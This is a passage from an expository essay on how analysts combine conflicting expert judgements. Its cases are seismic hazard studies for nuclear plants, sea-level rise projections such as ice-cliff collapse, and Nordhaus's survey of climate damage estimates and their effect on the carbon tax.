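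Oak Ridge's objection was sound. A regulator may have good reason to require plants to withstand more shaking than experts expect, but keeping a doubtful model in the average is a poor way to add that margin. The size of the margin then depends on how wrong the model is, and it was largest at rock sites for reasons unrelated to how dangerous those plants were.

### What the committee thought had gone wrong

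The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993. Its seven members, Budnitz and colleagues, concluded in their 1997 report that the differences between hazard studies were mainly procedural, not technical. In their view, earlier projects had given experts too little chance to question one another, had failed to show them what their answers implied, and had left nobody clearly responsible for the combined result.

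Feedback can matter a lot when an expert estimates the constants a and b in the earthquake rule. Suppose the expert's best estimates are a = 3 and b = 1, which imply an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more every 1,000 years. The expert also considers a = 3.5 possible, and any b between 0.9 and 1.1. If analysts treat the two answers as unrelated, some of their curves will combine a = 3.5 with b = 0.9, which implies such an earthquake every 80 years, and the expert may never have meant this. Budnitz and colleagues point out that high values of a usually go with high values of b. Combining a = 3.5 with b = 1.1 implies one every 1,260 years. An expert who saw the implied intervals could correct the mistake. Otherwise, the mistaken combination goes into the upper tail and raises the mean.

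Livermore's revision supports this diagnosis. In 1992 Livermore questioned the original experts again, along with several new ones, and worded the questions so that they could answer more precisely. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the gap between the mean and the median shrank significantly. The National Research Council describes the remaining difference from EPRI's results as a matter of small factors.

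However, the revision does not show that procedure was the only problem. Perhaps the model was also weak, and a poor procedure failed to catch it. In the preliminary results for Savannah River, the experts had narrowed their ranges for earthquake rates and paid more attention to random variation in shaking, but the fifth expert had also altered the disputed model. It is therefore impossible to tell from those results how much was due to better questioning and how much to the correction of a technical fault. The committee also chose not to investigate in detail what had gone wrong in each study.

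### Advocates, evaluators and an integrator

The committee's main proposal was to separate the roles that experts play. A proponent argues for a particular model, as scientists normally do in their own papers. An evaluator considers all the credible models, including any of their own, and judges how much weight each deserves. An expert who gives full weight to a single model is acting as a proponent, and the committee did not want to count that expert as an evaluator.

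An integrator then assembles the final distribution and takes responsibility for it. In simple studies, the integrator reads the literature and consults other specialists. For the most difficult questions, the committee recommended a panel of evaluators and a small team that both runs their discussions and combines their judgements. The panel members first give their own answers, then estimate what the wider scientific community would conclude. The aim was to represent the range of views that the informed technical community would hold if all its members had studied and discussed the same evidence.

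The experts need to agree only on a fair picture of their disagreement, which the committee thought much easier than agreeing on which model is right. It tried this in two workshops on ground motion. After long discussion, the participants still differed over which model they would choose if they could use only one, but they gave remarkably similar weights when asked to weight all the models.

Evaluators, like Tetlock's foxes, each combine several theories, so averaging their answers adds less than averaging the answers of committed proponents. Using evaluators prevents a single proponent from controlling the result, but it also makes the members' errors more alike. The close agreement at the workshops is therefore good evidence that the members understood one another, but weaker evidence that their weights were right.

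### When each expert should count equally

Budnitz and colleagues expected equal weights to suit most cases, but only after the discussions and under certain conditions. The experts should be equally credible. They should be independent or, since that is practically impossible, depend on one another to the same degree, which is one reason for showing them all the same data and models. Together, they should be an unbiased sample of the wider community.

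An outlier can break the last condition. Suppose a panel has five members. One holds a view that nobody else shares, and each of the other four has one colleague outside the panel who thinks the same way. The full community then has nine members, so the lone view deserves a weight of 1/9 and each of the others 2/9. Equal weights within the panel would instead give the lone view 1/5.

The committee gave a more extreme example from an earlier study, in which one expert had declared it certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale could occur throughout a large region. If only one specialist in a hundred would give that view significant weight, the committee suggested weighting it at 1/100, even if the expert was one of five on the panel. In the example above, giving the answer of 60 a weight of 1/100 and dividing the rest equally among the other four produces a mean of 4.3,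 compared with 15 under equal weights and 3.75 if the 60 is excluded.

The committee advised integrators not to spend time reducing an expert's weight if doing so would barely change the result, as is usually the case when the expert's hazard estimate is below average. This saves effort, but it means that integrators question unusually high estimates and not unusually low ones. In the same example, an expert who says 0.02 instead of 2 lowers the mean only from 15 to 14.6, so integrators have little reason to check whether that expert's model is any good. One low expert does little harm, but if several experts on a panel have missed the same danger, integrators who mainly examine high answers will not find it.

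### Criticism and later practice

The National Research Council liked the idea of an integrator and was impressed by the workshops, but its panel was not sure that experts can judge what the whole informed community thinks across all the relevant questions. This doubt is serious because the informed community is hypothetical. Most of its members have not studied the site or attended the discussions, so no survey could reveal what they would conclude, and an expert's guess about their views may just be the expert's own opinion.

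The council also complained that the committee had not shown in detail how it drew its lessons from earlier studies, and had cited only the Livermore and EPRI studies. It found some of the statistical methods more elaborate than the data justified. It suggested that an integrator's judgement might be at least as good as the committee's formulas for combining experts, and considered the full procedure too expensive for anything but critical facilities.

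The committee had wanted separate groups that followed its procedure to get comparable results. Comparable results are useful to a regulator, but two groups can agree and both be wrong. The procedure deals with confusion, poor communication and weak arguments, but it can't supply the records of large eastern earthquakes that would show which ground-motion model is right.

In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published practical guidance based on 15 years of experience with the procedure. Under its restated aim, studies should capture the range of "technically defensible interpretations" of the evidence, and nobody has to guess the opinions of a hypothetical community. A study by a team of integrators has the same standing as one with a formal panel of evaluators if the team consults proponents and other specialists in workshops and independent reviewers follow the work throughout. Updated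 guidance in 2018 added more advice on simpler studies and on when to revise an old one.

The procedure is now standard for nuclear sites in the United States. In 2004 a small team used three workshops to produce a new ground-motion model for the eastern states, and a later project produced a model of earthquake sources there. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the commission asked American plants to reassess their seismic hazard, and plants in the western states ordered new studies of this kind. USGS (2009) reviewed the experience of several projects, including PEGASOS (a study for Swiss nuclear plants) and an assessment of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) gives the commission more general advice on using expert judgement.

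### An error or a minority view

The case for leaving out the fifth expert is fairly strong. The working group had specific objections to how the expert had built the model, and a comparison with eastern records that anyone could repeat. It did not automatically trim the highest answer. The expert then changed the model. None of this required knowing the true hazard, because ground-motion models predict the shaking from ordinary earthquakes, which instruments can measure.

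The evidence had limits, though. Most eastern records came from small or moderate earthquakes, and a model that fits those badly might still be more accurate for large ones. Critics also examined this expert's work most closely because the results were so high. Screening out the climate models that projected the most warming seemed well founded too, until new evidence suggested that some of them might be right. The expert later changed models, but only after years of criticism of that one set of answers, so the change is weaker evidence than it seems.

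The aim adopted in 2012 provides a better test for such cases than the committee's original aim. Under the 1997 aim, the weight of a lone view depended on how many other specialists would share it, but a new theory has few supporters at first, whether or not it is correct. Under the 2012 aim, a view held by one person can keep substantial weight if it fits the data and its assumptions stand up to questioning. The fifth expert's original model would probably have done badly on both tests, but only the later one addresses the model's flaws.

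A later assessment of Savannah River estimated stronger shaking than the site's design values, which drew on the lower estimates from EPRI's study and Livermore's revised one. One of the main reasons was that newer models assumed more frequent large earthquakes near Charleston. This change was separate from the dispute over the fifth expert, which was about how far shaking travels.

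## Sea-level rise and the dispute over averaging experts' models

Critics of the fifth ground-motion expert could compare the disputed model with recordings of ordinary earthquakes. Glaciologists have no such check on theories of how a large ice sheet collapses, because none has collapsed since measurements began. Yet anyone who builds a sea wall today needs some estimate of sea level in 2100, so much of the argument about averaging experts with different theories has been about sea level. The sea-level argument began with a project at the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1990s.

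### Twenty reviewers and one distribution

A warmer climate raises the sea because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the ocean. Titus and Narayanan (1996), in *The Risk of Sea Level Rise*, linked models of these processes into a chain that runs from greenhouse gas emissions to sea level. They gave each of the chain's 35 uncertain numbers a probability distribution based on published research. They sent a 200-page draft to climate scientists and glaciologists and asked them to replace any distribution in their own field that they disagreed with. Where theories competed, the reviewers could also say how probable each model was. A computer then drew values at random 10,000 times and calculated the rise in sea level each time.

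Twenty researchers took part as reviewers, including some whose views earlier assessments had left out. Robert Balling, a climatologist, expected greenhouse gases to cause very little warming. Some glaciologists thought warming might make the West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse. Titus and Narayanan weighted all the reviewers equally. Each computer run used one reviewer's complete set of climate assumptions, one reviewer's Antarctic assumptions and one reviewer's assumptions about polar snowfall. This kept each reviewer's related beliefs together. For example, reviewers who expected less cold water to sink in the polar seas generally also expected less warming in Greenland.

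The combined distribution gave a 50% chance that climate change would add more than 34 cm to sea level by 2100, and a 1% chance that it would add more than 104 cm. In the results for 2200, the upper end depended heavily on whose climate assumptions the computer used.

| Climate assumptions | Rise with a 1% chance of being exceeded by 2200 |
|---|---|
| Balling | 0.9 m |
| Manabe or MacCracken | 3 m |
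| Schneider, Rind or Hoffert | 5 m |
| All reviewers, equally weighted | just over 4 m |

Balling estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 0°C to 0.7°C of warming, while the other seven climate reviewers estimated roughly 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Including his estimates lowered the median sea-level rise projected for 2100 by about 4 cm but hardly changed the upper end of the distribution. Balling saw almost no chance of a large rise, but he was one of eight reviewers, so leaving him out raises a 1% chance of such a rise to only about 1.1%.

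The glaciologist Robert Thomas had the opposite effect. He thought the ice sheet would respond strongly if its floating edges thinned. Under his assumptions, the 90% range for Antarctica's contribution by 2200 reached 225 cm, compared with 60 cm for most of the other reviewers. The combined distribution gave a 1% chance of more than 200 cm. Thomas's assumptions had only about an eighth of the weight, but they must account for at least half of that 1%. As with the fifth ground-motion expert, one person's theory accounted for much of the estimated risk that would matter most to a cautious planner.

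The reviewers' agreement on other points is weaker evidence than it seems, because the table they received was already filled in. Thirteen of them proposed distributions only after Titus and Narayanan telephoned, and one decided the draft's values were close enough. People who start from a given number usually adjust it too little, so some of the agreement may have come from the draft.

One of the forecasts can now be checked. Titus and Narayanan gave a 65% chance that over the following 30 years the sea would rise at least 1 mm a year faster than in the previous century, when they thought it had risen about 1.8 mm a year. It has since risen by about 3 mm a year, so the rise did speed up by at least that much. A single success at 65% is little evidence that the method works, and no evidence about the chance of a four-metre rise.

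### Keith's objections and the replies

The journal *Climatic Change* published the paper alongside editorials by David Keith and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. Keith had recently interviewed climate experts with Granger Morgan, an engineer who specialises in risk and public policy, and the two had reported each expert's answers separately. Keith made three objections to combining experts' answers.

The most basic objection is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true. Scientists learn from the same teachers and read the same papers, and the shares on a panel depend on who chose it. Suppose that seven reviewers give a median of 2.6°C for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, with the range above, and that an eighth agrees with Balling. The median of the combined distribution is then about 2.4°C. If the organisers add another reviewer who agrees with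 Balling, it falls to about 2.1°C, although nobody has learned anything about the climate.

Titus and Narayanan replied that they were not the experts, so they were in no position to call a model more or less likely than its support among scientists implied. This is a reasonable defence of weighting each theory by its support, but they did not weight theories that way. They deliberately invited people from neglected minorities and then counted each of them as much as anyone else, and nobody had measured what share of climatologists agreed with Balling.

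They argued more convincingly that equal weights are best if each opinion rests on an equal amount of independent information. Some of the disagreements met this condition. Hoffert and Rind relied on evidence from ancient climates and expected the poles to warm much more than the rest of the planet, while Manabe relied on a computer model that showed a smaller difference.

Keith next objected that analysts may average parameters but not models. If two experts use the same equation and disagree about one number in it, that number has a true value, their errors may cancel, and the average is a possible answer. Two theories of how an ice sheet moves can't be averaged in this way. If one implies that Antarctica will add nothing to sea level and the other that it will add two metres, both theories rule out the average forecast of one metre.

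Titus and Narayanan avoided the worst form of this mistake because each run used a single reviewer's Antarctic theory. Their result was a linear pool, which keeps both possibilities in the distribution. Keith's objection still applies to the weights, because a linear pool needs the probability that each theory is right, and counting the reviewers who hold each theory does not provide it.

Finally, Keith argued that whether to combine experts' forecasts depends on who will use the result. An engineer choosing the height of a dike needs a single distribution. Governments negotiating over emissions may be better off seeing where scientists disagree, since combining the forecasts would settle a dispute that they might want to examine themselves.

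Titus and Narayanan, who were writing for engineers, largely agreed about the difference between users. In their example, larger drainage pipes in Charleston, South Carolina, would be worth the cost if the chance of a one-foot rise in sea level within 40 years was above 30%. They argued that without a probability, engineers would in effect treat the medium forecast as certain, and that leaving out minority views would also make the future look more certain than it was.

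Paté-Cornell refereed the paper and opposed publishing the combined results. According to Titus and Narayanan, she wanted further rounds of discussion with the experts, and wanted the analysts to weight models and parameter values instead of people. If disagreement remained, she wanted the analysts either to choose the distributions themselves or to report each reviewer's results separately. *Uncertainties in global climate change estimates* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) cites the seismic committee's similar recommendations.

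The reply was partly practical. The project had a budget of $100,000, and the agency's managers had ruled out workshops as too expensive and slow. Most reviewers covered only their own field, so there were about two hundred possible combinations of their assumptions. Users who received two hundred distributions would probably average them anyway, and might do it wrongly. Titus and Narayanan conceded that their results depended on the choice of panel, but pointed out that weighting the models also implicitly weights the experts who proposed them.

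Morgan has consistently sided with Keith. *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the slides for a talk Morgan gave in 2014, advises that experts' judgements should generally not be combined. If the experts use very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. A panel should cover all the major views in a field, so counting its members' views is not like polling a statistical sample of voters. CCSP 5.2, the US Climate Change Science Program's guidance on uncertainty, which Morgan led, adds that an outlier may be right and everyone else wrong. It recommends analysing the decision separately under each expert's view to find out whether the disagreement matters.

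If the Charleston reviewers had all put the chance of a one-foot rise below 30%, or all put it above, the engineers would have had their answer without averaging. They would have needed to weight the estimates only if some were above 30% and others below.

Morgan also warns that analysts should never combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model, one whose output is not proportional to its input. The warning is right about averaged numbers. Suppose that flood damage grows with the square of the rise, and that two experts expect 0.5 m and 1.5 m. The damage at the average rise of 1 m is 1 unit, but the average of the two damages is 1.25 units. The warning does not apply to a linear pool of a single quantity, because its expected damage is exactly the average of the experts' expected damages. But pooling several linked quantities separately can create combinations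 that no expert believes. Titus and Narayanan had avoided both this mistake and the mistake of averaging numbers first.

Only Keith's point about headcounts went unanswered. Publishing the individual results beside the combined one, as Titus and Narayanan did for the climate reviewers, partly meets it, because a reader who thinks Balling was wrong can ignore his curve. But someone who needs a single distribution still has to weight the experts, and the weights need a better basis than who was invited to take part.

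### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, the Classical Model, which tests experts before relying on them. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke present it as a way to validate experts' judgements when data and models cannot provide all the information a decision needs.

Each expert first answers test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three numbers define four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

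Call these expected shares pᵢ and the shares that actually occur sᵢ. The mismatch between them is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

which is zero when they are identical. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For N questions, analysts find it by comparing 2N × I with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for judging such mismatches.

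Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. For the first, the truth falls into the four intervals 2, 8, 7 and 3 times. The 90% ranges therefore miss a quarter of the answers instead of a tenth, and the calibration score is about 0.27. For the second, the truth falls into each interval five times, so the 90% ranges miss half the answers and the score is about 0.00014.

The information score measures how narrow an expert's distributions are compared with an even spread over all plausible answers. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and is zero if calibration falls below a chosen cut-off. If the overconfident expert in the example has an information score of 1.6 and the other expert has a score of 1, the other expert still gets about 1,200 times as much weight. Narrow ranges help only experts whose ranges usually contain the truth.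 In practice, one or two people can end up with most of the weight.

For 33 studies, Colson and Cooke also calculated such weights from 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the other 20%. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies on the product of calibration and information. But the equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated, and performance weighting won because its distributions were much narrower. The result is mixed for coastal planners, who may prefer a wide range that contains the truth to a narrow one that is more likely to miss it.

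The method answers part of Keith's objection, since an expert's influence no longer depends only on having a seat on the panel. However, the test questions must be about things people can measure. An expert may know exactly how uncertain recent measurements of Greenland's ice are and still hold a false theory about what Antarctica will do in a much warmer world. The scores measure how well experts judge their own uncertainty, but give little direct evidence about which theory is appropriate for conditions nobody has observed.

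### Three upper limits from the same thirteen experts

In a 2013 study, Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist, and Willy Aspinall, a specialist in volcanic risk, used Cooke's method to combine 13 experts' estimates of how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level. The combined distribution gave a 5% chance that they would add more than 84 cm by 2100.

Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal reanalysed the answers in 2015. They thought the original study had barely discussed its most important finding, that the experts strongly disagreed. They weighted the experts equally and used a method that made the final range reflect this disagreement, and obtained a 95th percentile of 53 cm, with an interquartile range of 38 to 77 cm around it. They also showed that the original procedure was fragile, because changing just one assumption about the curve the analysts had fitted to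 the experts' answers raised the 95th percentile from 84 cm to 117 cm.

These differences are large enough to change the design of a sea wall, even though the experts' answers were the same each time. An expert who gives only three numbers doesn't specify the shape of the curve between and beyond them, so the analyst has to choose it.

How analysts summarise a disagreement matters just as much. Suppose one of five equally weighted experts gives a 25% chance of a contribution above 120 cm. That alone puts at least 5% of a linear pool above 120 cm, so the pool's 95th percentile can't be below 120 cm, whatever the other four believe. If the other four have 95th percentiles near 50 cm, the median of the five experts' 95th percentiles is also about 50 cm, which is a typical expert's upper limit. The pool describes the risk for a planner who doesn't know which expert is right, but it is only as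 credible as the outlying expert's theory. Analysts faced the same choice between two ways of combining epidemic models.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, corrected the critics' account of the 2013 study. The weights came from Cooke's method and did not use the experts' ratings of their own expertise. They also further analysed the critics' way of combining judgements. The critics, de Vries and van de Wal (2016), replied in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall and R. M. Cooke*.

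Each side had a sound point. The correction matters because test scores are a better reason for unequal weights than self-assessment, and equal weighting ignores those scores. But the critics' finding about the fitted curve holds even with better weights, because the change from 84 cm to 117 cm came from an assumption that no expert had made. De Vries and van de Wal changed both the weights and the method of combination, so the difference between 53 cm and 84 cm doesn't isolate the effect of performance weighting, and 53 cm can't be treated as a correction of 84 cm. No outcome will settle the matter before 2100, and even then a single value would be weak evidence of whether a 95th percentile was accurate.

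Bamber, Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues published a larger study in 2019. Twenty-two experts took part, 13 at a workshop in the United States and nine at one in Europe. The researchers calculated equally weighted and performance-weighted results. For 2°C of warming, the study's median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 is 26 cm, and the 95th percentile is 81 cm. For 5°C, the figures are 51 cm and 178 cm, according to the magazine Resources. With other sources of sea-level rise included, the 95th percentile for 5°C is above two metres.

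The study also asked experts how the different ice sheets' contributions were related, another assumption that can change the upper limit. Suppose the contributions of three ice sheets each follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 cm and a 95th percentile of 30 cm. The 95th percentile of the total is about 65 cm if the contributions vary independently and 90 cm if they always rise and fall together. In the study, including links between the ice sheets raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

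Only about 40% of the 22 experts passed the calibration test. This supports the case for testing experts, because equal weighting would give most of the influence to people whose stated ranges had proved unreliable. But the performance-weighted results then come from a small group, so a theory popular within it can have a large effect.

### The theory of collapsing ice cliffs

The 2019 study found that experts had become less certain since the IPCC's 2013 report, mainly because of doubts about how ice sheets move. A theory published in 2016 was one likely reason.

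Much of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground far below sea level, and floating shelves of ice at its edge slow its flow into the ocean. If warming destroys a shelf, it may leave an exposed ice cliff. A cliff that rises much more than about 100 m above the water could collapse under its own weight. Where the ground slopes downwards inland, each collapse would expose a taller cliff, and the retreat could continue without further warming. Glaciologists call this marine ice-cliff instability.

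Robert DeConto and David Pollard built the process into a model of Antarctica in 2016. In their model, Antarctica added more than a metre to sea level by 2100 under very high emissions. Twenty years earlier, most of Titus and Narayanan's reviewers had put the upper end of the 90% range for Antarctica's contribution at 15 cm.

A survey of 106 sea-level experts published in 2020 indicates how the idea of collapsing ice cliffs spread. Their forecasts for 2100 were similar to those in a survey five years earlier, but their forecasts for 2300 were higher, with longer upper tails. In written comments, experts attributed the higher upper estimates to recent studies of such collapses. They also gave a 45% chance that the rise by 2100 would exceed 98 cm under very high emissions, whereas the IPCC's 2013 range implied about a 17% chance.

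Averaging works less well if dozens of experts raise their upper estimates after reading the same few papers. Their errors are then correlated, and a larger panel does not reduce the error they share. Test questions about past ice loss would not reveal that error.

An upper percentile is also unusually sensitive to the probability given to a theory of this kind. Suppose the theory that ice cliffs will collapse implies at least a metre of sea-level rise by 2100, and every other theory implies less than 40 cm. The 95th percentile of the linear pool is above a metre if experts on average give the cliff theory a 6% probability, but below 40 cm if they give it 4%. Hardly anyone could defend choosing one of these probabilities over the other, yet moving from 4% to 6% would more than double the rise a cautious city should prepare for.

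Later work has mostly weakened the case for rapid cliff collapse this century. In 2019 Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalysed DeConto and Pollard's simulations and found that cliff collapse wasn't needed to explain past changes in the ice sheet. DeConto, Pollard and colleagues revised their model in 2021, and its median estimate of Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions fell to about 34 cm. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues pointed out that all projections that included cliff collapse had come from a single model. They put a more physically based rule for cliff collapse into three ice-sheet models and removed the floating ice in front of Thwaites Glacier, one of the most vulnerable parts of West Antarctica. This did not make the glacier retreat any further this century in any of the three models.

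Three models that use the same rule for cliff collapse are not fully independent, and the result doesn't show that cliffs can never fail in this way. In a 2026 comparison, ice-sheet models accurately reproduced a given rate of calving (the breaking off of ice at the front), and different ways of programming it made no consistent difference. This gives more confidence in the calculations, but modelers still have to supply the right rate.

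Evidence against one theory of rapid retreat is not evidence against all of them. In 2025 Naomi Ochwat and colleagues reported that in two months of 2022, Hektoria Glacier on the Antarctic Peninsula lost about 8 km of ice that had been resting on the seabed. They attributed the loss to thin ice lifting off a flat bed and breaking apart, which is a different process from cliff collapse. Other glaciologists doubt that the ice had been resting on the seabed. If Ochwat and colleagues are right, experts who gave high estimates because they expected ice cliffs to collapse may have been partly right about the danger for the wrong reason.

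### Keeping doubtful theories apart or merging them

The IPCC's 2021 report left ice-cliff collapse out of its main projections, which include only processes in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence. Those projections give a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 m by 2100 under very high emissions. A separate projection added low-confidence processes, using a model with collapsing ice cliffs and the 2019 expert judgements. On that basis, the IPCC said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. Readers can therefore see which part of the risk depends on the disputed theories, as Morgan and Keith had recommended. But the IPCC did not say how probable the low-confidence projection was, so engineers who need one distribution still have to decide how much weight to give it.

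Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2025) think that planners have sometimes given such theories too much weight. They propose that nobody should base near-term construction or planning on a scientific claim until a diverse group of experts has judged the evidence strong enough. Their main example is an influential study that projected rapid sea-level rise from Antarctica. They warn that planners who act too early on a new result may build the wrong defences, then lose confidence in the science when the estimates come down.

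It is harder to establish how much damage premature use has done. An early draft of their paper linked DeConto and Pollard's study to a 2017 US government report, which raised its most extreme scenario for 2100 from 2 m to 2.5 m. *Reply to Christopher Weaver* records that Weaver, a reviewer, called this account an error.

Robert Kopp, Robert Lempert and others also disagreed with the draft about using low-confidence processes in decisions. In *Responses to Community Comments*, Lipscomb and colleagues say they would include an unlikely process if scientists understand it well enough to support a probability, but they object to including one that is still too poorly understood to project reliably.

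This distinction is useful because a 2% chance based on evidence is very different from one that someone made up. But leaving a process out of a distribution gives it a probability of zero, which has no better support than the made-up 2%. Titus and Narayanan had made much the same point in 1996 about engineers who planned only for the medium forecast. Zero may be close enough for a drain that engineers can enlarge later, but it is harder to defend for a nuclear plant or a flood barrier that must last a century.

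The IPCC's 2021 report kept the ice-sheet models and the expert judgements apart. Other researchers have combined them into one distribution, using a method they call fusion. In the middle of the distribution, the method relies mainly on the models, which several groups have tested there. Towards the ends, it gives more weight to the experts, because the models may omit processes that could cause a very large rise. The resulting 90% range for 2100 is 0.3 to 1.0 m with low emissions and 0.5 to 1.9 m with high emissions. The researchers suggest that people who can tolerate little risk might plan for 1.9 m.

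The fusion weights the sources more carefully than an equal average does, giving each more influence where it is more likely to be appropriate. It also gives engineers the single distribution that Titus and Narayanan wanted for them. However, its upper end still depends on what experts believed in 2019, after DeConto and Pollard had published their theory and before Morlighem and colleagues tested it in other models. The figure of 1.9 m might well change if the same experts answered again today. With a record of the theories behind each expert's upper estimate, analysts could revise the figure without questioning everyone again.

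## Economic damage from climate change as seen by economists and natural scientists

To estimate what climate change will cost the world economy, economists need to know how it will affect sea levels, harvests, health and wildlife, and how people will adapt. Natural scientists study these effects, while economists study how people adapt and what the damage costs, so their theories cover different parts of one question. In the early 1990s the economist William Nordhaus asked members of both groups what share of world output would be lost to climate change. One expert said zero and another said 21%.

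### One survey and three disciplines

For *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) interviewed 19 people: ten economists (himself included), four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. He described three warming scenarios: 3°C by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. For each scenario, the experts estimated the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the loss.

Eighteen people answered this part. Roughgarden and Schneider (a climatologist who had taken part in the survey) reanalysed the answers in *Climate Change Policy* (1999). They averaged each discipline's middle estimates for the two 2090 scenarios and drew a curve of the form d = aTᵇ through them, where T is the warming in degrees and d is the fraction of output lost.

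| | Fitted damage function | Loss at 3°C | Loss at 6°C | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 0.0231 T¹·⁵⁷ | 13.0% | 38.5% | 2 |
| Environmental economists | 0.0218 T¹·⁰¹ | 6.6% | 13.3% | 3 |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 0.0022 T¹·⁸⁷ | 1.7% | 6.3% | 13 |
| Whole group | 0.0067 T¹·⁵³ | 3.6% | 10.4% | 18 |

The numbers in the last column, which the paper does not give, can be worked out from the individual answers it prints. The natural scientists' averages match those of two respondents, who gave 21% and 5% at 3°C. The environmental economists' averages match those of three, who gave 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%. The other 13 answers average 1.4%, slightly below the fitted curve. The figure for the whole group is the unweighted mean of all 18 answers, so each discipline's influence depended on how many of its members Nordhaus had invited.

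With so few people, the gap between disciplines is much less clear than it looks from the curves. Two of the three environmental economists gave much the same answers as the mainstream economists, and the third accounted for most of the group's average. The two natural scientists' answers differed by a factor of four, and the lower one was closer to the highest of the 13 other answers (3%) than to the higher one. The survey shows that a few people who knew a lot about climate were very worried, but not what natural scientists in general would have said.

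### What trimming removed

The same 18 answers for 3°C of warming support very different summaries.

| Method | Loss at 3°C |
|---|---|
| Mean without the three highest and three lowest answers | 1.8% |
| Median | 1.9% |
| Mean of all 18 answers | 3.6% |
| Mean of the three disciplines' averages | 7.0% |

Nordhaus used the first method, a trimmed mean, when he tested how sensitive his climate-economy model was to damage estimates. Trimming the same number of answers from each end lowered the average because the answers were skewed toward high damage. The three lowest were 0%, 0.3% and 0.3%, so dropping them had little effect. The three highest, 5%, 16.3% and 21%, made up two-thirds of the total of all 18. As Roughgarden and Schneider point out, every natural scientist who had answered was among the high outliers, so trimming removed all of the natural scientists' answers.

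Trimming, like the epidemic hubs' medians, can discard either a mistake or the only panelists who hold a particular theory. Critics of the fifth ground-motion expert compared that expert's model with recorded earthquakes before leaving it out, whereas a trimmed mean excludes people because of their answers, without anyone examining their reasons.

Roughgarden and Schneider included all 18 respondents. They knew of Keith's argument against averaging rival models, but thought each discipline had too few respondents to analyse separately. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's three estimates and averaged the distributions with equal weights, which is a linear pool. Most respondents thought the loss was more likely to be far above their middle estimate than far below it, so the pool has a long upper tail. At 3°C, the most likely loss is close to zero, but the mean is 4.04%,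 and the chance of losing more than a tenth of world output is above 10%.

Most of that chance comes from two people. The most pessimistic respondent was 90% sure of a loss above 10% and, with a weight of 1/18, contributes five percentage points. The next most pessimistic, an environmental economist, contributes between three and five more. At 6°C by 2090, the pool gives a 4% chance that world output will halve. Nobody else's high estimate for that scenario was above 30%, so nearly all of the 4% comes from the same two people.

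### The effect on the carbon tax

Nordhaus's own model, DICE, compares the cost of climate damage with the cost of cutting emissions to calculate the carbon tax that best balances them. In it, Nordhaus assumed that 3°C of warming would reduce world output by 1.33%. He started with measurable losses of about 0.25% of American output, raised this to 1% to allow for everything he could not measure, and increased that by a third because many other countries are more vulnerable.

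Roughgarden and Schneider ran DICE 1,000 times, each time with a damage function drawn at random from the pooled distributions. The table gives the resulting optimal taxes in 1990 dollars per ton of carbon.

| | 1995 | 2055 | 2105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE with Nordhaus's damage estimate | 5 | 15 | 22 |
| Median of the 1,000 runs | 23 | 52 | 67 |
| Mean of the 1,000 runs | 40 | 84 | 110 |
| 95th percentile of the runs | 193 | 383 | 517 |

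For 1995 the mean tax is almost eight times Nordhaus's. About a third of the difference comes from the survey's higher average damage. The rest arises because the tax in DICE is not proportional to the damage, so a few catastrophic runs greatly raise the average. If Roughgarden and Schneider had averaged the damage first and run the model once, they would have gotten a tax of only about $17 and missed most of the effect of the experts' disagreement.

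Each run calculates the best tax for a world in which the damage is known, but a government has to choose one tax without knowing which expert is right, so the mean of $40 isn't exactly what it should charge. The result is better evidence that the pessimists' answers matter than it is for any particular tax.

### What the respondents disagreed about

Nordhaus specified how much the world would warm and by when, so the experts were not disagreeing about climate sensitivity. They could still disagree about what that warming would do to ice sheets, rainfall or ocean currents, how well economies would adapt, and which losses count as economic damage.

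There is some evidence about the last of these. Nordhaus also asked what share of the damage would show up in the standard national accounts, which measure goods and services that people buy and sell. *Expert Consensus on the Economics of Climate Change* (Howard and Sylvan, 2015) reports that the average answer for 3°C of warming was about 62%. Roughgarden and Schneider found that people with higher damage estimates tended to put more of the loss outside the accounts, such as in human health and the survival of species. One economist told Nordhaus that the existence value of species was irrelevant: "I don't care about ants except for drugs." An ecologist could agree with this economist about how many species will disappear and still give a much higher figure for the damage.

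This can't account for the whole range. Even if half of the highest estimate lay outside markets, the remaining loss would be over 10% of output, more than five times the median estimate for total damage. Roughgarden and Schneider also left the two highest and two lowest respondents out of this comparison, so it excludes the people who disagreed most.

Another respondent warned that losing genetic diversity might substantially lower incomes in the tropics. That is an empirical claim about markets. A single question about lost output mixes such claims with judgements about what is worth protecting, and so does the mean of the answers.

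### Averaging facts and averaging values

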